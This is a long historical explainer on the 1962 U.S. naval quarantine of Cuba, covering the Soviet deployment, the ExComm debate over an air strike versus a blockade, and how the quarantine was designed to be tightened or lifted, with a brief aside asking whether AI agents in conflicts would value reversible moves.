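# The 1962 Naval Quarantine of Cuba as a Gradual and Reversible Form of Coercion

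## What was the naval quarantine of Cuba?

The naval quarantine of Cuba was a limited blockade that the United States Navy maintained around the island from 24 October to 20 November 1962, during and just after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The Soviet Union had been secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, ninety miles from the United States. President John F. Kennedy ordered the Navy to turn back ships carrying missiles, bombers or the equipment to run them, and to let other cargo through. He chose this over bombing the missile sites or invading the island. "Quarantine" was the official American name for the blockade. On 28 October the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. The U.S. State Department, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*, calls the crisis the moment when the two superpowers came closest to nuclear conflict.

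| Date in 1962 (Washington time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 October | An American spy plane photographs missile sites in western Cuba |
| 15 October | Analysts in Washington identify the missiles |
| 16 October | Kennedy sees the photographs and calls his advisers together |
| 22 October, 7 p.m. | Kennedy reveals the missiles on television and announces the quarantine |
| 23 October, 7:06 p.m. | Kennedy signs the proclamation that orders it |
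| 24 October, 10 a.m. | The quarantine takes effect |
| 28 October | Khrushchev agrees to withdraw the missiles |
| 20 November | Kennedy ends the quarantine |

Kennedy's proclamation, *Interdiction of the Delivery of Offensive Weapons to Cuba* (1962), set the quarantine to begin 39 hours after his speech. Until then, a ship could still turn around without meeting an American destroyer.

### The missiles and their discovery

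On 24 May 1962, the Soviet defense minister, Rodion Malinovsky, and the chief of the general staff, Matvei Zakharov, presented Khrushchev with a plan code-named Anadyr. Malinovsky and Zakharov (1962), in *Memorandum from Malinovsky and Zakharov on deployment of Soviet Forces to Cuba*, proposed sending 40 launchers, 60 ballistic missiles and 60 nuclear warheads. Twenty-four of the launchers were for the R-12, a medium-range missile that could reach Washington, and sixteen were for the R-14, which had about twice the range. About 44,000 troops would also go, each with a set of civilian clothes, along with antiaircraft missiles, bombers, patrol boats and short-range cruise missiles with another 80 nuclear warheads. Crews could prepare an R-12 position within ten days of reaching it, but an R-14 site needed about four months of construction.

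The deliveries fell short of these plans. The nuclear historian Robert Norris has traced the warheads ship by ship. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, Norris (2012) reports that a freighter landed 90 of them at the port of Mariel on 4 October, including 36 for the R-12s, and that another 68 reached Cuba on 23 October, the day before the quarantine began, for a total of 158. The 24 warheads for the R-14s were never unloaded. Kristensen and Norris's *Cuban Missile Crisis* gives the same total for the start of the blockade. Nearly 100 of the 158 were for short-range weapons that Soviet troops would probably have fired at an American landing force. Officials in Washington, including Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara, did not believe that the warheads for the missiles had arrived, and they learned of the short-range warheads only decades later.

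American sailors and pilots had watched Soviet shipping to Cuba grow all summer. According to the U.S. Navy's *The Naval Quarantine of Cuba, 1962*, an average of 14 Soviet dry-cargo ships a month called at Cuban ports from January through July, more than twice as many in August, and 46 in September. Informants in Cuba described long boxes, convoys and tight security on the docks. None of this proved that ballistic missiles were on the island, since Moscow was openly sending Cuba other arms. Kennedy warned the Soviet government on 4 and 13 September against placing offensive weapons there. Between those warnings, on 11 September, the Soviet government publicly declared that everything it had sent was for defense.

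On 14 October a U-2, a reconnaissance plane that flew at about 70,000 feet, took the photographs that proved the missiles were in Cuba. It covered the area around San Cristóbal, in the west of the island, where the last American photographs, taken on 29 August, had shown no missiles. On 15 October analysts identified medium-range missiles in a picture of a truck convoy near the town of Los Palacios. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, has published the picture. Further photographs soon showed two sites for the longer-range missile under construction at Guanajay. McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, brought the evidence to Kennedy's bedroom on the morning of 16 October.

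Kennedy then kept the discovery of the missiles secret for six days. At *The President's News Conference* (1962) of 20 November, he explained that he had needed to learn the full extent of the buildup, settle on a response and consult his allies. The Soviet government did not know he had discovered the missiles, so he had time to think before he had to act publicly.

### Who decided, and what each side feared

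Kennedy did this thinking with a small circle of advisers, who first met on 16 October. He formally established the group only on the day of his speech, in *National Security Action Memorandum 196* (1962), as the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm. He chaired it and named twelve other regular members by office. From the State Department came Secretary Dean Rusk, Under Secretary George Ball and Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow whom the National Security Council's *Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (1962) list as ambassador-at-large. McNamara sat for the Defense Department with his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, and General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The others were Vice President Lyndon Johnson, Attorney General Robert Kennedy (the president's brother), Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon, CIA director John McCone, Bundy,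 and the president's counsel and speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen. Outsiders, including former secretary of state Dean Acheson, joined some sessions. Over about a week of debate, the group moved from an air strike toward a blockade.

Several of these men later wrote the first histories of the crisis, which portrayed a cool president making the Soviets back down. Kennedy had taped the meetings, so historians can check these accounts against the transcripts, which came out slowly until 2004. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, a review of six decades of scholarship, finds that historians now tend to see the crisis as a dangerous draw, reached through last-minute compromise and a good deal of luck.

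The United States feared the missiles partly because Cuba was so close. In his *Radio and Television Report to the American People* (1962), Kennedy told viewers that the medium-range missiles could hit Washington, Mexico City or the Panama Canal, and that the longer-range ones would threaten most major cities in the hemisphere. He also feared for his credibility. He had publicly warned against such missiles in September, and he said in the speech that the United States could not accept them if its friends and enemies were ever to trust its commitments again. Congressional elections were two weeks away, and his critics already called his Cuban policy timid.

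The crisis also raised fears about West Berlin, which was under Western protection but lay deep inside Communist East Germany. Soviet and East German troops there heavily outnumbered the American garrison, and NATO's war plans relied on nuclear weapons. Kennedy and his advisers at first suspected that Khrushchev had put missiles in Cuba to trade them for a Western withdrawal from the city. That suspicion seems to have been wrong. Morgan notes that Khrushchev never raised Berlin during the crisis, and the theory has almost disappeared from the literature because no one has made a persuasive case for it. The administration also had to assume that Moscow would answer a move against Cuba with one against Berlin, and Kennedy used his speech to warn against it.

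Khrushchev (1962), in *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*, the message of 28 October in which he agreed to withdraw, wrote that he had sent the weapons because Cuba was "under the continuous threat of an invasion". He was justifying a retreat, so his explanation calls for caution, but the fear had grounds. In April 1961 the United States had landed an army of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in a failed attempt to overthrow Fidel Castro. It followed this with a covert CIA program against Castro and exercises for an assault on a Caribbean island. According to the Navy's own report, on 6 October 1962, eight days before the U-2 flight, the American commander in the Atlantic ordered the highest readiness for plans to bomb and invade Cuba and replace its government. Two days later he recommended carrying the invasion out. Khrushchev could not have known of the order or the recommendation.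 Kennedy had not decided to invade, but from Moscow it would have been hard to tell contingency plans from a decision to invade.

Khrushchev also wanted to narrow a wide gap in nuclear arms. Kristensen and Norris estimate that at the peak of the crisis the United States had about 3,500 nuclear weapons ready to use and the Soviet Union perhaps 300 to 500. Only about 42 Soviet land-based missiles could reach American territory from Soviet territory. Gilpatric had publicized the imbalance in an October 1961 speech, and Utz (1993), in *Cordon of Steel*, a Navy history of the crisis, writes that Khrushchev took this as a personal and political affront. He also resented the fifteen American Jupiter missiles in Turkey, near the Soviet border. Morgan ranks the defense of Cuba and the missile balance as the two chief motives but allows that they may have been inseparable in Khrushchev's mind. The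 May plan fits that reading, since it combined missiles that could reach American cities with coastal defenses against a landing.

### Coercion, and steps that leave something in hand

The quarantine could stop ships, but it could not remove the missiles already in Cuba. Kennedy needed Khrushchev to order their removal. This made the quarantine a form of coercion, which means using threats or limited force to change what an opponent chooses to do. An air strike, by contrast, could have destroyed missiles without Khrushchev's agreement.

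Coercion comes in two forms. Deterrence aims to stop an opponent from acting, as when Kennedy announced that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba as a Soviet attack requiring "a full retaliatory response". Compellence, a word from the economist Thomas Schelling, aims to make an opponent act or undo something, as when Kennedy called on Khrushchev in the same speech to withdraw the weapons. Compellence is usually harder because the opponent has to change course visibly, whereas an opponent who is deterred can claim never to have meant any harm. The quarantine involved both. Soviet captains could comply by staying away from Cuba, but Khrushchev could satisfy Kennedy only by dismantling launchers he had already installed and shipping them home.

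A graduated step applies part of the available pressure and leaves stronger moves for later. Kennedy began by banning a short list of weapons and said he would extend the quarantine to other cargoes "if needed". He added that he was not denying Cubans the necessities of life, as the Soviets had tried to do to Berliners in 1948.

A step is reversible if whoever took it can end it and restore roughly the earlier situation with little difficulty or loss. Kennedy ended the quarantine by withdrawing his orders, effective 6 p.m. on 20 November, as the *Official Note from the US Embassy in Moscow* (1962) informed the Soviet foreign ministry. Merchant ships could then sail to Cuba as they had in September.

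Gradual coercion is often reversible too, but it need not be. If Kennedy had bombed a single missile site and held back the rest of his air force, the step would have been gradual, because he would have used a small part of his strength and kept the rest as a threat. But it would not have been reversible, because no later order could have brought back the Soviet soldiers who died there or removed the pressure on Khrushchev to respond to their deaths.

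Reversibility is also a matter of degree, and the quarantine was less reversible than its peaceful ending suggests. The proclamation allowed the Navy to use force against a ship that refused its directions, so one captain's refusal could have led to violence that Kennedy could not undo. He could not take back his speech either, and lifting the quarantine with the missiles still in place would have damaged the credibility he had staked on their removal. Lost time could not be recovered either. Soviet crews kept working at the sites during the quarantine, and by 28 October, according to the Soviet general who commanded the missile troops, six to eight missiles were operational.

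It is hard to judge what Kennedy gained and risked by starting with a move he could withdraw, partly because historians disagree about how much the quarantine contributed to the outcome. Utz credits American naval and nuclear strength with leaving Khrushchev little choice but to find a way out. Other accounts give more weight to the bargain that accompanied the withdrawal of the Soviet missiles, in which the United States promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Comparing the quarantine with an air strike is harder still, because no strike took place and the nuclear warheads on the island would have made one far more dangerous than Kennedy's advisers knew.

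The question now applies to AI agents as well as presidents. An AI agent is an AI system, today usually built on a large language model, that takes actions toward a goal over many steps. It can come into conflict with another agent, a company or a government, and may have to choose between a move that settles the matter at once and a weaker one that it can take back. Whether AI agents would see any value in the weaker move is partly an empirical question about how current models behave in a crisis, and partly a question about what an agent with its own goals would gain by keeping its actions reversible.

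## Why did Kennedy choose a blockade over an air strike?

Kennedy began the crisis leaning toward bombing. On 16 October he showed the U-2 photographs to Adlai Stevenson, the US ambassador to the United Nations, and said he supposed the alternatives were to wipe the missiles out from the air or to disable them some other way. Stevenson urged him to look for a peaceful solution first. That evening Kennedy told his advisers that he wanted to be ready to strike by the weekend but had not decided to do it. By 20 October he had chosen a blockade. Tapes, minutes and memoranda record much of the debate in between, but Kennedy did not tape either of the two meetings at which the blockade prevailed.

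### 16 October: three kinds of attack and a middle course

Kennedy taped the evening meeting of 16 October. In the transcript, which appears in Naftali and Zelikow's *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, he numbers three military choices: a strike on the missiles alone, a general strike that would also hit aircraft and antiaircraft sites, and an invasion. McNamara estimated that the first would take at least 50 to 100 sorties (flights by one plane) and the second perhaps 700 to 1,000 a day for five days. An invasion would need between 90,000 and more than 150,000 men.

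Kennedy wanted to keep the narrow strike available because he thought it was the easiest option to defend politically and the least likely to spread into a wider war. Bundy agreed that the punishment would fit the crime. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, preferred no military action at all to a narrow strike, which they argued would give up the advantage of surprise and leave planes in Cuba free to attack the United States. Kennedy told Taylor not to let the Chiefs "knock us out on this one".

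McNamara introduced the blockade at the same meeting, as a course between diplomacy and bombing. The Navy would stop further offensive weapons from reaching Cuba, American planes would watch the island indefinitely, and the United States would threaten to attack the Soviet Union itself if Cuba made any offensive move. He said at once that the idea had major defects, and Kennedy did not take it up. After the president left, with the tape still running, McNamara explained it again to Bundy, Ball and a few others. He thought the missiles barely changed the military balance and were mainly a domestic political problem, because Kennedy had promised in September to act. A blockade was a way of acting. Bundy pointed out that the Navy would have to shoot at any ship that refused to stop, and Ball wondered whether a blockade might draw the country in more deeply than an attack.

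McNamara repeatedly asked that night how the United States would stop after the first hundred sorties, and nobody could answer. He asked the State and Defense departments to write down the likely consequences of each course. Robert Kennedy drew a different conclusion. If American planes destroyed the sites, he said, the Soviets could rebuild them in six months, and the Navy would then have to blockade the island and sink Russian ships anyway. Perhaps it was better to "get it over with, and take our losses". He also asked whether some incident at Guantánamo Bay, the American naval base in Cuba, might supply a pretext for war.

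### 17 and 18 October: the strike loses some of its supporters

Kennedy's advisers met without him on 17 October and had no settled view, according to McCone's memorandum of that day in the CIA's collection of documents on the crisis. Charles Bohlen, a diplomat and Soviet specialist, wanted to write to Khrushchev and Castro first. McNamara and Taylor objected that talks would give Soviet crews time to finish and camouflage the missiles. Acheson wanted to attack without any talks. That evening Rusk proposed waiting until the following week, hitting the medium-range missiles with 52 sorties, and sending Khrushchev a message as the attack began. Thompson argued strongly for a blockade, and at one point so did Taylor, though he opposed it for the rest of the week.

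New photographs that arrived overnight showed evidence of sites for the longer-range missiles. McNamara, alarmed, telephoned McCone early on 18 October and said the discovery called for faster and more decisive action. When the advisers met Kennedy at 11 a.m., however, McNamara warned that a strike would kill several hundred Soviet citizens and that Moscow would retaliate in Berlin or elsewhere in ways the United States could not control. McCone thought that McNamara was reconsidering his earlier support for military action. Ball now said that a strike without warning was unacceptable.

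Kennedy revealed little of his own view. He said that an attack would divide the alliance and that doing nothing would destroy confidence in it. He then asked his advisers to form two groups, one to study a slow course that began with a blockade and went further only as needed, and the other to study a fast, large strike. In *Memorandum by McCone, October 18*, a paper asking the intelligence agencies for their views, McCone reduced the choices to accepting the missiles, blockading Cuba under a declaration of war, or attacking it in one of four strengths. Diplomacy was no longer a separate choice, as it had been in McNamara's list two days earlier.

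Kennedy met the group again that night, and several of those present came away believing that he had tentatively chosen a blockade. The next day McCone explained the reasoning to the heads of the intelligence agencies. The main argument, he wrote, was that a blockade began a positive action that "could be intensified at our will or could be relaxed" as circumstances changed. Air strikes and invasion would wait on developments. He also noted that a blockade would drag on, leave the missiles already in Cuba in place, and be awkward to defend because the United States had nuclear missiles at its own foreign bases.

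### 19 October: the argument for striking now

Kennedy met the Joint Chiefs at 9:45 the next morning. *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001) contains the full transcript. Taylor explained that the Chiefs wanted to bomb the known missiles by surprise, watch the results from the air, and then blockade the island so that no replacements could arrive.

General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, argued that a blockade on its own would warn the Soviets, who would hide their mobile missiles in the woods. The United States would then drift into a war on worse terms, with missiles aimed at its southeastern airfields. He called this almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich. Admiral George Anderson, the chief of naval operations, said that a blockade would not affect equipment already in Cuba and would bring an immediate confrontation with the Soviet Union, because Soviet-bloc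 ships were carrying the arms. General Earle Wheeler of the Army thought that combining a surprise strike, a blockade and an invasion was the lowest-risk way to protect Americans from a missile attack.

This case was serious because a later strike would meet more finished launchers and better-prepared defenses, and American pilots could surprise the crews only once. On Berlin, Taylor said that American promises depended on credibility, which inaction in Cuba would damage, and LeMay said that the Soviets had backed down before when the United States stood firm. But LeMay was wrong to assume that the Soviets could move the missiles into the woods. Naftali and Zelikow note that the medium-range missiles and their equipment were far too large to move into dense woods, which American officials understood only some days later. General David Shoup, the Marine commandant, said he could not see how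 to explain attacking Cuba over missiles that added to an existing threat, since missiles based in the Soviet Union had endangered the United States for months.

Kennedy told the Joint Chiefs that Khrushchev could not let an American air strike kill a lot of Russians without responding. Kennedy expected the Soviets to seize West Berlin, which would leave him no answer except nuclear weapons. The European allies, who cared much more about Berlin than about Cuba, would then blame Washington for losing it. He expected a blockade to cause trouble over Berlin too, and told the Chiefs that none of his alternatives was satisfactory.

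The debate resumed at the State Department later that morning, and Leonard Meeker, a department lawyer, took the minutes (Teaching American History, *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis*). Bundy said he had changed his mind during a sleepless night and now favored a strike. A blockade would work slowly if at all, he argued, and the publicity would bring pressure from the United Nations for a negotiated settlement, whereas a strike would present the world with an accomplished fact. Acheson, Dillon and McCone also wanted to strike. Taylor said a strike would be feasible for only a few more days, because after that the missiles would be operational. It was "now or never", so choosing a blockade meant giving up the strike. Acheson had reached the same conclusion, according to *Handwritten notes of meeting made by McCone, October 19* (McCone, 1962). He argued that a blockade would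 leave the missiles in place, they would become operational, and the United States could never act against them again.

If Taylor was right that an air strike had to come before the missiles were operational, the blockade was much less flexible than it looked, because each day of it left less time for the strike that was supposed to back it up. But the deadline was less definite than Taylor made it sound. By 19 October the photo analysts had already judged the two sites near San Cristóbal operational, although McNamara doubted it. When Rusk asked the next day whether the United States dared to attack operational missiles, Taylor answered that attacking them carried less risk than leaving them there. By his own reasoning, an attack would become more dangerous as sites were finished, but not impossible on a particular day. Whether waiting did make the missiles more dangerous depends on what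 the Soviet crews achieved in the following week.

### The argument for starting with a blockade

Nobody could promise Kennedy that bombing would destroy every missile, and one surviving launcher might be enough to hit an American city. On 16 October Taylor said the pilots would never get everything. On the 19th LeMay thought the Air Force could guarantee hitting the missiles it knew about, but the next day McNamara told the president that a strike would destroy two-thirds of the missiles at best.

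A strike would also kill Soviet troops. McNamara's estimate of the deaths rose from several hundred on 18 October to several thousand on 20 October, when he was describing the Chiefs' full plan of 800 sorties. He believed there were 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet personnel in Cuba. Moscow had planned to send about 44,000, so even his higher estimate may have been too low. Thompson, the former ambassador to Moscow, warned on 19 October that killing Soviets in Cuba could mean nuclear war.

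Robert Kennedy opposed a surprise attack on moral as well as practical grounds. He told the State Department meeting that he too had just spoken with the president. He said that a sneak attack would recall Pearl Harbor, and that in its 175 years the United States had not been that kind of country. He wanted an action that showed American determination but left the Soviets "some room for maneuver to pull back". That afternoon, Rusk similarly said he wanted a planned action followed by a pause in which both governments could step back, so that one move would not lead to the next until they reached general nuclear war.

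The case for a blockade assumed that stopping Soviet ships would not itself start the fighting. On 20 October the intelligence agencies forecast Moscow's reactions to different American moves in a Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11-19-62. McNamara summarized it for Kennedy that afternoon, saying that the Russians would not use force to push their ships through. The analysts had been more guarded, writing that the Soviets "might risk violent encounters" in trying to penetrate a blockade and might answer American force at an equivalent level. They did not expect the Soviets to use major force around Cuba or retaliate forcefully elsewhere, "at least initially", but did expect serious harassment on the roads to Berlin at some stage.

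The analysts thought the Soviets could respond to a blockade by protesting, threatening, and waiting to see whether the Americans fired first, whereas an attack on Cuban soil would immediately put them under great pressure to inflict some comparable injury. Other parts of the estimate helped the advocates of force. The analysts thought a quick, successful invasion somewhat less likely than a limited strike to provoke Soviet retaliation outside Cuba. They did not believe Khrushchev would stop the deployment if Kennedy merely demanded a withdrawal, and they warned that aircraft or submarines might bring nuclear warheads through even a total blockade. The estimate therefore supported a blockade as the safer opening move but gave little reason to think it would remove the missiles.

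### The compromise: a blockade first, a strike in reserve

The two working groups met separately on the afternoon of 19 October and then criticized each other's plans, spending about two hours on the blockade paper and a little over half an hour on Bundy's strike paper. During the discussion, McNamara and other Defense Department representatives concluded that planes could still attack later if a blockade produced no results. This contradicted Taylor's claim that the government had to choose between the two. Robert Kennedy noticed the change, and by the end of the day he firmly favored a blockade as the first step and said it was clear what the decision should be. He had also argued that afternoon that facing and eliminating the Soviet threat now would be better for the next generation, and a blockade let him postpone the use of force without giving it up.

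Dillon's position shifted in a similar way. According to Naftali and Zelikow, he argued that a blockade could serve as an ultimatum, with more pressure or an attack to follow if Khrushchev did not yield. Advisers who had wanted to bomb could support this because it dealt with the missiles already in Cuba, and those who could not accept a surprise attack could support it because it gave the Soviets a chance to back out. Over five days, most senior advisers changed position at least once.

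| Adviser | 16 to 18 October | 19 October | 20 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rusk | Proposed a strike of 52 sorties | One action, then a pause | Blockade; no sudden strike |
| McNamara | Outlined a blockade, but McCone counted him for military action until the 18th | Blockade | Blockade, then negotiation |
| Robert Kennedy | Talked of getting a war over with | Blockade as a first step | Blockade, then a strike if work on the sites continued |
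| Dillon | Opposed consulting Khrushchev before acting | Quick strike | Blockade, then a strike after 72 hours without a response |
| McCone | Supported a strike | Quick strike | Blockade with a 72-hour ultimatum |
| Bundy | Liked the narrow strike, then preferred no action | Surprise strike | Surprise strike |
| Taylor | Briefly favored a blockade | Surprise strike | Surprise strike |

The compromise left a large disagreement unresolved over whether to negotiate for the missiles' removal. McNamara saw the blockade as the way to open negotiations, and thought the United States would have to give up something in return, probably its own missile bases in Turkey and Italy. On 18 October he had called the ultimatum version "the more dangerous form of the blockade". Dillon thought the missiles were not negotiable.

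McNamara's position is unclear. At midday on 20 October, Taylor told the Chiefs that McNamara wanted an "in-between plan" of a five-day blockade and then a strike, according to the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 20*. A few hours later, McNamara told Kennedy that threatening Khrushchev with an air attack was too risky. McNamara may have wanted the strike as an unannounced next step, or Taylor may have simplified what he heard. Historians cannot check this because the notes date from 1976 and the Chiefs' original transcripts were apparently destroyed.

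### 20 and 21 October: Kennedy decides

Robert Kennedy telephoned his brother in Chicago on Saturday morning, 20 October, and asked him to come back. The president pretended to have a cold, canceled his campaigning and met the advisers at 2:30 p.m. The National Security Council's executive secretary wrote the official minutes, which are an unusually full summary.

McNamara presented the blockade and conceded that it would take a long time, cause political trouble at home, and perhaps make the United States look weak. Taylor repeated that this was the last chance to destroy the missiles. Sorensen disagreed, arguing that the buildup would end if Soviet ships did not force their way through. Kennedy noted that about fifty missiles might be operational by mid-December and said that he and his advisers might one day wish they had acted earlier. Dillon and McCone each proposed a 72-hour limit.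 Gilpatric, who usually let McNamara speak for the Defense Department, said that the choice was between limited and unlimited force. He was willing to consider a strike later but opposed starting with one.

Kennedy's own reason was that if the blockade began on Sunday, they would know by Monday or Tuesday whether work on the missiles had stopped, and could better choose the next move. This is what economists call option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. He said he was ready to go ahead with the blockade and ordered preparations for an air strike within three days, against the missiles and their sites only. He rejected Stevenson's suggestion to offer to leave Guantánamo, and he would discuss the missiles in Turkey and Italy only if the Soviets raised them. He also put off deciding whether to add fuel to the banned cargoes.

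Taylor told the Chiefs that evening, "This was not one of our better days," and said that Rusk, McNamara and Stevenson had cast the decisive votes. Kennedy had told Taylor he knew the Chiefs were unhappy and asked for their support. Taylor had promised it but made clear that they opposed the decision. Wheeler said he had never thought he would live to see the day when he wanted to go to war. Naftali and Zelikow instead write that Kennedy adopted the plan of Thompson, Dillon and McCone, with vital support from his brother, and telephoned McCone that night to say so. Both accounts could be right if Rusk, McNamara and Stevenson persuaded Kennedy to choose a blockade over a strike, and the others persuaded him to keep a strike in reserve.

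Kennedy considered the air strike once more on Sunday, 21 October, when General Walter Sweeney, who was planning it, briefed him. In the State Department's *Memorandum of conversation among the President, Attorney General, Secretary of Defense*, McCone records that McNamara and Taylor again told Kennedy they could not be sure of destroying every missile. They gave a figure of 90 percent, but McCone's wording leaves it unclear whether this was the chance of destroying all the missiles or the share they expected to hit. Taylor recommended attacking the next morning without warning, while Robert Kennedy and McCone advised against surprise. Everyone agreed that any strike would have to include airfields and some antiaircraft sites, and that military action would have to end in an invasion. McNamara said landings could begin within seven days of the first bombs, according to Teaching American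 History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962).

Former president Dwight Eisenhower had told McCone that morning that bombing without an invasion would settle nothing. He endorsed beginning with a blockade, accepting that the warning it gave would be a military handicap. That evening Vice President Johnson complained that a blockade amounted to locking the barn after the horse was gone, but he reluctantly came around after hearing, among other things, that Eisenhower supported it.

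### Did the debate change the decision?

Historians disagree about whether the ExComm reasoned its way to the blockade or Kennedy led it there. History News Network's *Capturing History as it Really Happened in October 1962 (Part 4)* takes the second view, at least for the 19 October meeting with the Chiefs, arguing that Kennedy met them "to reveal, not to consult about, his decision". Some evidence supports this. The advisers had tentatively agreed on a blockade the night before. Kennedy argued with the generals about Berlin for much of the meeting, and after he left, Wheeler told the others that the president plainly wanted the blockade.

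Naftali and Zelikow agree that Kennedy still favored a blockade that morning, but think he had become less sure of it, perhaps because of the Chiefs' arguments or because Bundy had just changed sides. Before leaving Washington, Kennedy asked Bundy to keep the air strike option open. The source is a private record that Bundy made after the crisis, and Bundy had wanted the strike, so it is weaker evidence than a tape. But the request fits the rest of Kennedy's conduct. Minutes earlier he had asked the Chiefs how soon they could attack and how well a strike would work, and at a meeting on Saturday, 20 October, he ordered one prepared. Naftali and Zelikow treat that meeting as the moment of decision.

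Kennedy probably preferred a blockade by the night of 18 October and did not commit himself until the 20th. His advisers did not all agree on an answer, since Naftali and Zelikow count four rival approaches among the people in the room that afternoon. But they did give him a version of the blockade that most of them could accept. Kennedy also worked to win their support, asking his brother to "pull the group together" as he left on the 19th, then reassuring McCone and appealing to Taylor on the 20th.

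The claim that time changed the outcome is stronger. On 16 October Kennedy's instructions were almost entirely about bombing, and Rusk was proposing a strike the next day. If Kennedy had had to choose then, he would probably have chosen some kind of air attack. But time did not make everyone more cautious. Bundy and Taylor argued more firmly for a strike as the week went on, and the photographs that arrived on 18 October made delay look more dangerous.

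Kennedy also lost little by deliberating for the first few days, because the military could not have acted sooner. McNamara told him on the 16th that the earliest possible strike was Saturday the 20th, since analysts had to read new photographs and planners had to prepare target folders for the pilots. The Chiefs preferred Tuesday the 23rd. Meanwhile, McNamara and others worked out what would follow the first bombs. By Sunday, everyone at Sweeney's briefing thought that the small, politically defensible strike Kennedy had liked on the 16th had become the opening of an invasion.

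## How was the quarantine designed to be tightened, loosened or lifted?

Kennedy needed smaller steps he could take before the air strike he was holding in reserve, and the quarantine gave him several. He could change which goods it covered, which ships the Navy stopped, how far from Cuba it stopped them and how much force it used, and he could usually change one of these without changing the others.

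This flexibility took extra work. Since 3 October the Atlantic Fleet had held a plan for a total blockade, which the Joint Chiefs could have started with one short message. A limited blockade needed new orders, so Admiral Robert Dennison, the American commander in the Atlantic, and Vice Admiral Alfred Ward, who would command the ships, drew up an operating plan on the afternoon of 20 October. Kennedy handled the invasion preparations in the same way, approving them one by one instead of starting the existing plan and its timetable. He had in mind Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, a history of how Europe's leaders became trapped by their own war plans in 1914. This approach required so many detailed instructions that they overloaded military communications.

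### A short list that could grow

Kennedy's proclamation banned surface-to-surface missiles, bombers, bombs, air-to-surface rockets and guided missiles, warheads for any of these, and the equipment to support or operate them. It also let Secretary of Defense McNamara add "any other classes of materiel", so he could tighten the quarantine by directive, without a new proclamation.

According to the State Department's *Minutes of the 506th Meeting of the National Security Council*, Dillon and McCone argued on 21 October for stopping all military equipment at once. Kennedy limited the quarantine to offensive weapons because he expected to know within 48 hours how the Soviets would react, and in particular whether they would turn their ships back rather than submit to inspection. McNamara agreed that the quarantine should cover offensive weapons first and all weapons later if necessary. Kennedy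 added that he could still impose a total blockade.

Fuel was the most likely next addition to the list of banned goods. According to the National Security Council's minutes of the 20 October meeting, Ball wanted to ban petroleum from the start. Rusk objected that this would blur the distinction between removing the missiles and bringing down Castro, and Kennedy preferred to wait, possibly as long as a week. Taylor told the Joint Chiefs that evening that fuel would probably be added during the week, according to the State Department's notes of their meetings. Dropping fuel from the list was the only major change to the Navy's plan.

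The advisers kept open the option of banning fuel. On 23 October they agreed to leave it out at first and to keep re-examining the decision, according to the JFK Library's *Minutes of Meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council* (1962). Three days later McCone said the Soviet tanker *Bucharest*, which the Navy had let through, carried only oil, "which is not now contraband", according to the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Sixth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962). An options paper in the CIA's *Background Material for 25 October* (1962) included a ban on fuel that would last until there was clear evidence that the missile bases were gone.

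Kennedy never imposed a fuel ban. It would have been easy to announce and withdraw, and would not in itself have killed anyone, but it would have changed the quarantine's purpose. Walt Rostow, a State Department official whose committee was planning further steps, thought existing estimates understated the economic damage a ban would do, but he cared even more about its political effect. According to the State Department's *Rough notes of Rostow committee meeting, October 26*, he wanted to show American determination and convince Castro's supporters that the regime's days were numbered. Rusk had warned about this confusion of aims. Khrushchev could give up the missiles and still have an ally in Cuba, but he would have had less reason to do so if he thought the United States would keep putting pressure on Castro afterwards. A ban would also have had the Navy blocking more Soviet ships, since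 six of the 25 heading for Cuba on 23 October were tankers.

Even the short list affected ordinary trade. Kennedy wanted the Navy to stop ships of every nationality, including allied ships, because he expected this to discourage allied shipowners from continuing to trade with Cuba.

Aircraft were a bigger gap, as the intelligence agencies had warned, and Taylor thought an effective air blockade would be very hard to set up. McNamara proposed shooting down any plane the United States knew was carrying warheads. According to the U.S. Navy, the Joint Chiefs included an air quarantine in their orders but suspended it until they heard from higher authority. A destroyer can hail a freighter, fire across its bow and search it, whereas a fighter pilot has few choices between watching a transport plane and shooting it down. Washington relied on diplomacy instead. Kennedy asked Ball to make sure the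 Soviets could not use the airport at Dakar, Senegal, and Guinea refused Soviet planes landing and overflight rights.

### The 39 hours before it began

On 21 October, Admiral Anderson proposed a 24-hour grace period after Kennedy's speech so that Moscow could radio its ships instructions on what to do if Americans stopped them. The Joint Chiefs had already been planning on a 24-hour delay, and Kennedy's advisers meant to use the time to win approval from the Organization of American States (OAS), a regional body that included most countries in the Americas.

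Kennedy gave 39 hours' notice instead of 24, probably for practical reasons. A 24-hour period would have ended at 7 p.m. on 23 October, just before he signed the proclamation. Most of the warships left port on 22 October and reached their positions only by the morning of the 24th. Starting at 10 a.m. also meant that the first encounters would probably happen in daylight, when ships could read each other's flags.

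The delay let some cargo through. The Soviet freighter *Leninsky Komsomol*, which was carrying bombers, was already well inside the American line when the quarantine began and reached Cuba that day. Kennedy accepted a few more weapons on the island to give Khrushchev a chance to avoid a confrontation at sea.

### The name and the legal basis

Rusk suggested the word "quarantine" on 20 October. When the advisers debated it the next day, they understood that it had the same legal meaning as "blockade". Rusk preferred it for political reasons, because it avoided comparison with the Soviet blockade of Berlin. The Navy's report gives a different but compatible reason, that other countries could have taken "blockade" to mean an act of war. Even so, State Department officials told reporters that the action had the essential elements of a blockade, namely inspection, visit and search. The newspaper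 story that quoted them was headlined *U.S. Begins Blockade of Cuba; Grim Warning Issued To Russia*.

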